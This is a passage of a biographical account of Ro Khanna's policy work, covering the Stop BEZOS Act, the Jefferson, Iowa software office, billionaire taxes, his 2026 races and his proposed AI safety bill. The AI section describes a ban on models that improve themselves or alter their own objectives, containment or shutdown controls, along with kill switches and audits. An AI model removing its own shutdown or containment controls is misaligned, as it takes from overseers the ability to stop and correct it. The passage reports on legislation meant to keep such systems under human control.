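In September 2018 Sanders and Khanna proposed the Stop Bad Employers by Zeroing Out Subsidies (Stop BEZOS) Act, named after Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The bill would have made companies with at least 500 employees pay a tax equal to the value of certain federal benefits their workers received, including food stamps, Medicaid, housing assistance and free school meals. The sponsors reasoned that taxpayers were subsidizing low wages at very profitable companies, and that a company could avoid the tax by raising wages.

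The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group that usually defends these programs, objected strongly to the bill. Eligibility depends on a worker's household as well as the wage. If two people do the same job for the same pay, but one is single with no children and the other is raising three children alone, the parent is much more likely to qualify for benefits, so the bill would make the parent more expensive to employ. The center warned that companies would avoid hiring single mothers and others who seemed likely to need help, and would have a new reason to lobby for cuts to the programs.

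The sponsors replied that the bill barred large employers from asking job applicants whether they received benefits, but the center had the better argument about the design. A manager can often guess from an address or a mention of children, and it is hard to prove why someone wasn't hired. Higher pay also wouldn't always have removed the tax. A full-time worker on $15 an hour earns $31,200 a year, which was below the usual 2018 gross income limit for food stamps of about $32,600 for a family of four.

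The bill was more effective as pressure on Amazon. On October 2, less than a month after the bill's introduction, the company announced a $15 minimum wage for its American workers, about 250,000 employees and another 100,000 seasonal staff. Bezos said Amazon had listened to its critics, and Talking Points Memo described the raise as a response to the bill. Sanders and Khanna probably affected the timing, but unemployment was also below 4%, Amazon was about to hire for the holidays, Target had already promised $15 by 2020, and unions had campaigned for that wage for years. Amazon also ended bonuses and stock awards for hourly workers, which offset part of the gain for some of them. Sanders and Khanna next proposed to bar large companies from buying back their own shares unless they paid at least $15, with Walmart as the main target.

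### *Dignity in a Digital Age*

Khanna brought these causes together in *Dignity in a Digital Age: Making Tech Work for All of Us*, which Simon & Schuster published in February 2022. The paperback came out in 2023 under a new title, *Progressive Capitalism: How to Make Tech Work for All of Us*.

The book's main argument is that the digital economy has concentrated wealth in a few cities, so people elsewhere have to choose between a good career and the town where their family lives. Khanna thought that choice was unfair and politically dangerous. He made the argument bluntly in WNYC Studios' *Representative Ro Khanna on Elon Musk and the Tech Oligarchy*, saying that people in places that had supplied the country's coal and steel watched $12 trillion "pile up in my district". His remedies included technology institutes at land-grant universities and community colleges, $80 billion for fast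 internet, and incentives for the government to buy software from rural companies.

Khanna's case for data rights follows the 2018 principles. He argues for worker power on the grounds that new jobs will not bring dignity if employees have no say in how companies treat them. He had already cosponsored the Reward Work Act, which would let employees of publicly traded companies elect a third of the board.

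In the Philadelphia Inquirer, Bunch (2022) wrote favorably about the idea in *A progressive Dem’s plan to save ‘Trump Country’*. The main objection predates the book. Eduardo Porter, an economics writer for the New York Times, had argued that agglomeration, the tendency of investment to go where talent and innovation already are, was among the strongest forces in the American economy and a reason that rural revival programs kept failing. A software company in San Jose can replace an engineer within weeks, and an engineer who leaves can find another employer without moving. A town with one software office offers neither advantage. Remote work weakens the argument, but it also lets the company hire in any other town or country.

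### Jefferson, Iowa

Khanna had a test case for the jobs idea in Jefferson, a town of about 4,300 people an hour northwest of Des Moines. The plan began locally, when Chris Deal, an engineer who had moved back home, suggested that Pillar Technology, an Ohio software company, open an office there. Linc Kroeger, a Pillar executive from small-town Iowa, took up the idea. High school students would study software at a new career academy, train further through a community college and then work for Pillar without leaving the county.

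Khanna heard about it in the summer of 2018 and questioned Kroeger for two hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Big Tech’s congressman is betting on Iowa*. That December he brought technology executives to town. Kevin Scott of Microsoft promised $25,000 in scholarships, Brad Garlinghouse of the payments company Ripple said he would fund a computer lab, and the investor Greg Sands offered $50,000 for the best local business idea. Axios' *Silicon Valley rep tries to bring tech jobs to small-town Iowa* (2018) described the project as an alternative to sending technology work overseas.

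Pillar planned 25 to 35 jobs at $55,000 to $75,000 a year, in a town where the median household income was just under $45,000. Associated Press (2018) reported up to 30 workers, in a $1.7 million office.

More than 500 people, including Iowa's governor, came to the opening of the Rural Forge in September 2019. Accenture, a global consulting company, had bought Pillar by then. Hayden (2019), in *Jefferson draws a crowd at Rural Forge opening*, described the Forge as a remote office for Pillar employees and said a training academy would follow, in partnership with Des Moines Area Community College and the agricultural company Corteva. Corteva pledged $187,500 toward 25 computer science scholarships.

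Six months later the pandemic closed the office. Deal later told the county's development board, according to Raccoon Valley Radio, that the office was unlikely to reopen soon and that the town might look for other uses for the building. Accenture had replaced the unpaid training with an internship at $20 an hour. Three groups had gone through it at the Des Moines community college, but only one person had applied for the apprenticeship that followed. The expected salary of $40,000 to $50,000 was below the lowest pay in the original plan.

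| | Plan in 2018 | Deal's later update |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Open from mid-2019 | Closed in the pandemic |
| Jobs | 25 to 35 | One applicant for an apprenticeship |
| Pay | $55,000–$75,000 | $40,000–$50,000 |

The pandemic is a partial excuse, since nobody could have planned for it and Accenture shut its offices everywhere. But software companies kept hiring, and their employees worked from home. If Jefferson had been producing programmers Accenture wanted, the company could have employed them without an open office. The shortage of applicants suggests that the route from classroom to job had a problem that a building could not have solved.

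Jefferson was also an unusually favorable place to try the idea. David Swenson, a regional economist at Iowa State University, had told The Christian Science Monitor that a couple of technology companies could not rescue a town unless it first had good schools, fast internet and places people wanted to live. Jefferson had town-wide high-speed internet and was renovating its center, and 68% of the county's voters had approved a bond of about $21 million, largely for a new high school and career academy. It also had help from a congressman with access to Microsoft. One project can't show whether the idea works, and most small towns would start with fewer of these advantages.

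Khanna had said that Jefferson needed to succeed before he could think about expanding the model, but News From The States' *Democrats can win back rural areas by bringing back jobs* reported that he continued to cite it. He next worked with Google and eight colleges in eight states to give more than 100 students a $5,000 stipend and an 18-month technology credential, an approach that did not depend on one employer opening an office.

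### Economic patriotism

By August 2022, when Khanna toured the Midwest, he was talking as much about factories as about software. He wanted to rebuild American industry through public investment, targeted tariffs and export promotion, a program he called economic patriotism. It revived the argument of *Entrepreneurial Nation* with a harder line on trade. In an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that year, he wrote that opening trade with China around the turn of the century had sped up the loss of American industry. He had already moved in this direction in 2016, when he came out against the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration had negotiated.

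The program was also an electoral strategy. In *How Democrats can win back factory towns*, Khanna and Zach Wahls, an Iowa state senator, argued that Democrats could use industrial policy to regain working-class voters. They called for an "inclusive populism" with honest discussion of immigration and race. Politico followed Khanna through Indiana that August. According to a summary by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, the mayor of New Castle, who had voted for Trump in 2016, told Khanna he hoped the congressman was running for higher office. Renato Mariotti, a friend from college and law school, said people built a national network like Khanna's only if they had presidential ambitions. Khanna said he would not run in 2024.

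Factories suit many of these towns better than software offices do, because factories need land and power, and many of their jobs don't require a degree. But new plants tend to employ few people for their cost, as the consultant Michel Baudin pointed out in his review of Khanna's first book. When Intel announced two chip plants near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2022, it planned to spend $20 billion and employ 3,000 people, or almost $7 million for each permanent job.

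## The break with tech donors, 2025–2026

After the Democrats lost the 2024 election, Khanna began campaigning far outside his district. In the spring of 2025 he held town halls in Republican districts and rallies in closely contested ones, with a stop in Anaheim, California, on March 23. He also spoke at a large Los Angeles rally organized by Sanders, where he attacked Elon Musk's political power. News India Times' *Ro Khanna is everywhere* treated the tour as groundwork for a 2028 presidential campaign. But a law about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein did more than the tour to make Khanna nationally known.

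### The Epstein files and the China committee

In July 2025 Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Epstein Files Transparency Act. It required the Justice Department to publish its unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The department could black out details that identified victims, but it could not withhold records to spare anyone embarrassment.

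Speaker Mike Johnson did not want a vote on the bill, so Massie used a discharge petition, which forces a vote without the leadership's consent once 218 members, a majority of the House, sign it. Every Democrat signed, but only three Republicans joined Massie, and the petition stalled one signature short. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had won a special election in September, added the last signature when she took her seat on November 12. With a vote certain, Trump dropped his opposition. The House passed the bill 427–1 on November 18, the Senate agreed the same day, and Trump signed it on November 19, 2025.

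The department released the files in stages, with many names blacked out, and in February 2026 it let members of Congress read uncensored copies. Khanna and Massie objected that the department had hidden six men's names for no clear reason. Khanna read all six aloud on the House floor and described the men as wealthy and powerful. The Justice Department then said that four of them had no apparent link to Epstein and had appeared only in a photo lineup. Khanna blamed the department for not explaining why it had hidden the names. The law did require an explanation, but he could have asked before publicly connecting four people to a sex trafficker. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over floor speeches, so the men could not sue him for naming them.

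According to The Western Journal, a conservative site, the partnership with Massie also brought Khanna to the attention of podcasters who had once supported Trump, such as Shawn Ryan. Massie, who had clashed with Trump on other issues too, lost his 2026 primary to a challenger Trump backed.

In January 2026 Khanna became ranking member of the House select committee on China, which investigates and recommends policy but cannot send bills to the floor. Some of its work is bipartisan. In November, for example, its senior Republican and Democrat asked Mercedes-Benz about its ties to China and its technology partnerships there, according to Khanna's office. His role on the committee gave Khanna a reason to speak about AI as a foreign policy issue.

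### Two taxes on billionaires

Many of the investors and executives who financed Khanna's campaigns against Honda had expected him to speak up for their industry. In 2014 he had wanted to keep the lower tax rates on capital gains. He broke with many of these donors at the end of 2025, when he supported the billionaire tax, a proposed one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion.

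A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, drafted the tax as a ballot initiative, mainly to replace federal money that Congress had cut from health care. It would apply to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and they could spread payments over five years. A resident worth $2 billion would owe $100 million, or about $20 million a year. When journalists reported that Peter Thiel, who had supported Khanna in both races against Honda, might leave the state, Khanna answered with a line he credited to Franklin Roosevelt: "I will miss them very much."

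In March 2026 Khanna and Sanders proposed a separate federal tax of 5% a year on billionaires' wealth. They estimated that it would raise $4.4 trillion over a decade and wanted to use part of the money for $3,000 payments to people in low- and middle-income households.

Both taxes have a 5% rate, but California would charge its tax once, while the federal tax would apply every year. Under the federal tax, a $100 billion fortune that earned nothing would shrink to about $60 billion in ten years. If it earned 7% a year, it would grow by less than 2% a year after tax. It would need a return of almost 5.3% a year to stay level. Supporters want the federal tax to slow or reverse the concentration of wealth as well as raise money.

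Founders objected most strongly to paying tax on wealth they could not spend. A founder who owns 20% of a private company valued by investors at $6 billion has a stake worth $1.2 billion on paper. The California tax on it would be about $60 million, even if the founder's only income was a salary and the company later failed. The initiative partly addressed this objection by letting owners defer some of the tax on assets that are hard to sell. The objection is stronger against the federal tax, which would be annual. If the founder had no other wealth and sold shares each year to pay it, at a constant valuation, the stake would shrink from 20% to about 16% after four payments. The tax would then stop because the stake would be worth less than $1 billion.

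Governor Gavin Newsom and other opponents also warned that billionaires would leave California. Moving after January 1, 2026, would not exempt them from the one-time tax, but the state would lose their income tax in later years. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on budgets, expected the measure to raise tens of billions of dollars, then probably reduce income tax revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year. At $1 billion a year, it would take 50 years to lose $50 billion. The initiative would probably leave the state ahead for a long time, unless many more billionaires left than the office expected or new founders also stayed away for fear of a second tax.

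The federal tax would be harder to escape by moving, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Its main legal problem is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Opponents say a wealth tax is direct, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Khanna supports both taxes because he believes extreme inequality endangers the country and, eventually, innovation. In a 2026 op-ed for Fox News, he cited the economist Gabriel Zucman's finding that about 19 billionaires held $3.4 trillion, which Khanna put at 12.5% of annual US output. The share is closer to 11% of 2025 output, but the difference barely affects his argument. He wrote that a nation could not survive with "islands of prosperity and seas of despair". In his 2022 book, he had made a similar point about inequality between places and proposed spreading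 technology jobs around the country. By 2026 he also wanted to tax the fortunes directly.

Some Democrats think Khanna changed his position on the tech industry because the politics changed. Otterbein (2026), in *2028's thirstiest presidential prospect*, reported their complaint that he had praised the industry early in his career, then became one of its major critics to get attention. His allies told her that he had sincerely changed his mind. Supporting the tax was a politically risky way to get attention, though, because it turned rich people in his own district against him months before a primary.

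### The challenge from Ethan Agarwal

Ethan Agarwal, a 40-year-old tech entrepreneur, entered the June 2026 primary to campaign on that anger. Bloomberg Government's *Billionaire Tax Backlash Fuels Primary Challenge to Khanna* (2026) called his bid a long shot. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, was donating to his campaign, and Agarwal also hoped for support from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya.

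As of June, Agarwal had raised $676,000, compared with Khanna's $12.6 million. Bloomberg Government had put Khanna's campaign fund at nearly $15.5 million in March, probably a higher figure because it included money left over from earlier elections. As a challenger in 2013, Khanna had wealthy backers and more cash than the incumbent. Agarwal had some similar backers but far less cash, and he faced a nationally known incumbent.

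Critics also pointed to stock trading by Khanna's family. Members of Congress must report their own trades and those of their spouses and dependent children, and Khanna's filings list thousands of trades. He said that a trust makes the trades and that he does not direct them. He also supports a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.

Published totals for the trading differ because some count every purchase and sale, while others add up the value of the trades. A manager who makes small adjustments to a large portfolio can produce a very high count. The value is always an estimate, since filers report each trade as a range, such as $1,001 to $15,000. Neither total shows whether anyone used inside information. An outside manager makes that less likely, but Khanna can still learn from his own filings which companies his family owns, and he votes on laws that affect them. A qualified blind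 trust, which federal ethics law recognizes, would keep that information from him.

Khanna won 62.3% of the primary vote, a result The Intercept (2026) called "resounding". Ritesh Tandon, a Republican entrepreneur, also advanced to the November election, eliminating Agarwal. Agarwal had needed to finish second to set up a race between two Democrats, like the one in which Khanna beat Honda.

Khanna beat Tandon in November to win a sixth term. He led by more than 42,000 votes the morning after the election (Chowdhury, 2026, *California’s Ro Khanna beats Indian American challenger Tandon*), but that margin was provisional because California counts mail ballots for weeks. The victory is weak evidence of the district's view of the billionaire tax, because a Democrat would almost certainly have won there anyway. The primary is better evidence, because voters who disliked the tax could choose a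 well-connected Democrat instead, and most primary voters still chose Khanna.

### From a new "New Deal" to an AI bill

Khanna's argument about AI grew out of his argument about wealth. On February 20, 2026, he and Sanders held a town hall at Stanford University on taxing billionaires and the future of AI. During the year he argued for binding rules that companies would have to follow even when a competitor was catching up. In August he called for a new "New Deal", referring to Roosevelt's economic programs of the 1930s. Porter (2026) reports in *Dem Star’s Allies Fire 2028 Starting Gun Days After Rout* that Khanna also described the 2028 election to NPR that month as a "breaking point", after which the country might see either a revolution or a reordering of its economy.

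Khanna first set out his ideas for AI safety law in a five-step plan on X. It called for government certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency. Semafor contrasted this stricter approach with a bipartisan Senate bill that was gaining support. OpenAI had also said it wanted to work with Congress on national safety rules, so by then the dispute was largely about how strict the rules should be and who would write them.

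Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act on September 29, a day after CNBC reported on a summary he had shared with it. He said he wanted to "give voice to the AI safety community" and had based the bill on talks with nonprofits rather than on requests from AI executives. The nonprofits included Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests what AI models can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Khanna told CNBC there was "a civilizational extinction risk".

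The main provision is a temporary ban on recursive AI, meaning AI that designs or improves its own successors with little human involvement. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), the bill would cover models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. With the first kind, each version could build a better one so quickly that people would not have time to test a model before its successor replaced it. The second kind could remove the controls people would need to stop it. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

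The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, the most capable AI models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside each frontier lab and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for kill switches, which shut a model down, and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

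Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorized model. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The penalties for employees are probably more useful because they apply before a disaster, when an engineer under deadline pressure can still refuse to switch off a safeguard.

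Khanna may not have introduced the bill yet. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described it as forthcoming. The latest news on his office's website, up to November 17, includes a child care bill and a proposed commission on the Trump administration but not the AI bill. Any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, so he would then have to introduce it in the new Congress either way.

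The bill is narrower than one Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23. Their bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It also has harsher penalties. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

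Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits their bill would ban. Khanna's bill could have a similar problem. Suppose a model writes most of the code for training the next one, while engineers review the code and decide when to run it. A regulator could classify this as recursive self-improvement or ordinary programming, depending on how strict it was. Unless the bill specified how much human control is enough, it would leave the most important decision to the new agency.

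The ban also raises the question of China, on which Khanna's position is hard to reconcile. In early December he led a shadow hearing, an unofficial session that the minority party holds without the power to compel witnesses. The three witnesses included Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reported that Khanna called losing the AI race to China "an economic and national security nightmare". He said Congress had to regulate and tax AI to protect jobs and limit inequality, but could not do so if Chinese models became the world's default.

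At an earlier shadow hearing, Khanna had proposed a treaty with China. Both countries would pause recursive self-improvement and artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities. They would also require kill switches and audits, and verify each other's compliance. In September he had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about working with China on AI safety. But in December he conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Trump in the White House.

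If his ban became law before a treaty, American labs would have to stop work that Chinese labs could continue. By Khanna's reasoning, the United States could then lose the lead it needs to regulate AI at all. The bill includes export controls and a request that the administration seek enforceable agreements, both meant to limit this risk. Khanna could also argue that the labs closest to building recursive AI are the most dangerous ones to leave alone, whichever country they are in. That defense is reasonable, but it means accepting some risk of falling behind.

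His short-term proposals avoid most of this conflict. At the December hearing he listed three areas where the United States and China could act quickly, starting with internet security. Anyone can download China's leading open models, and he said they had far fewer safeguards against use in cyberattacks than American models. He argued that Beijing had its own reasons to regulate these models, because a collapse of critical infrastructure would hurt China as much as the United States. Such a deal would not require either country to slow its most advanced research.

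### A possible presidential campaign

Two days after the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won the House and the Senate, allies of Khanna launched "Run Ro", a draft committee led by former Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and the progressive strategist Nomiki Konst. A draft committee can raise money and recruit supporters for someone who has not declared. Konst said the group launched early so that the primary debate would start from a "progressive populist perspective".

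Khanna told MS NOW in November that he was thinking about a run, and he told Politico he would decide "sometime over the holidays". He had already toured states that vote early in the primaries. Otterbein reported on December 6 that he had done almost everything a candidate does except announce. She also cited Spotify data showing that he appeared on podcasts 242 times during the midterm cycle, more than any other candidate.

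He would compete for the voters who supported Sanders in 2016 and 2020, possibly against Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had not said whether she would run. He has also moved closer to those voters on Israel. TrackAIPAC, a group that campaigns against the pro-Israel lobby's influence, opposed him in 2024, largely because of his legislative record. It endorsed him in June 2026, and The Intercept reported that he was the first member of Congress the group had endorsed after opposing. He later called for an end to American aid and military sales to Israel.

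His role in the new House depends partly on whether the China committee survives. A ranking member often becomes chair when his party wins a majority, but the House must vote in January 2027 on whether to renew this committee. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Republican chairman John Moolenaar argued for keeping the committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* also favored renewal, with a new mandate that includes finding ways to cooperate with Beijing.
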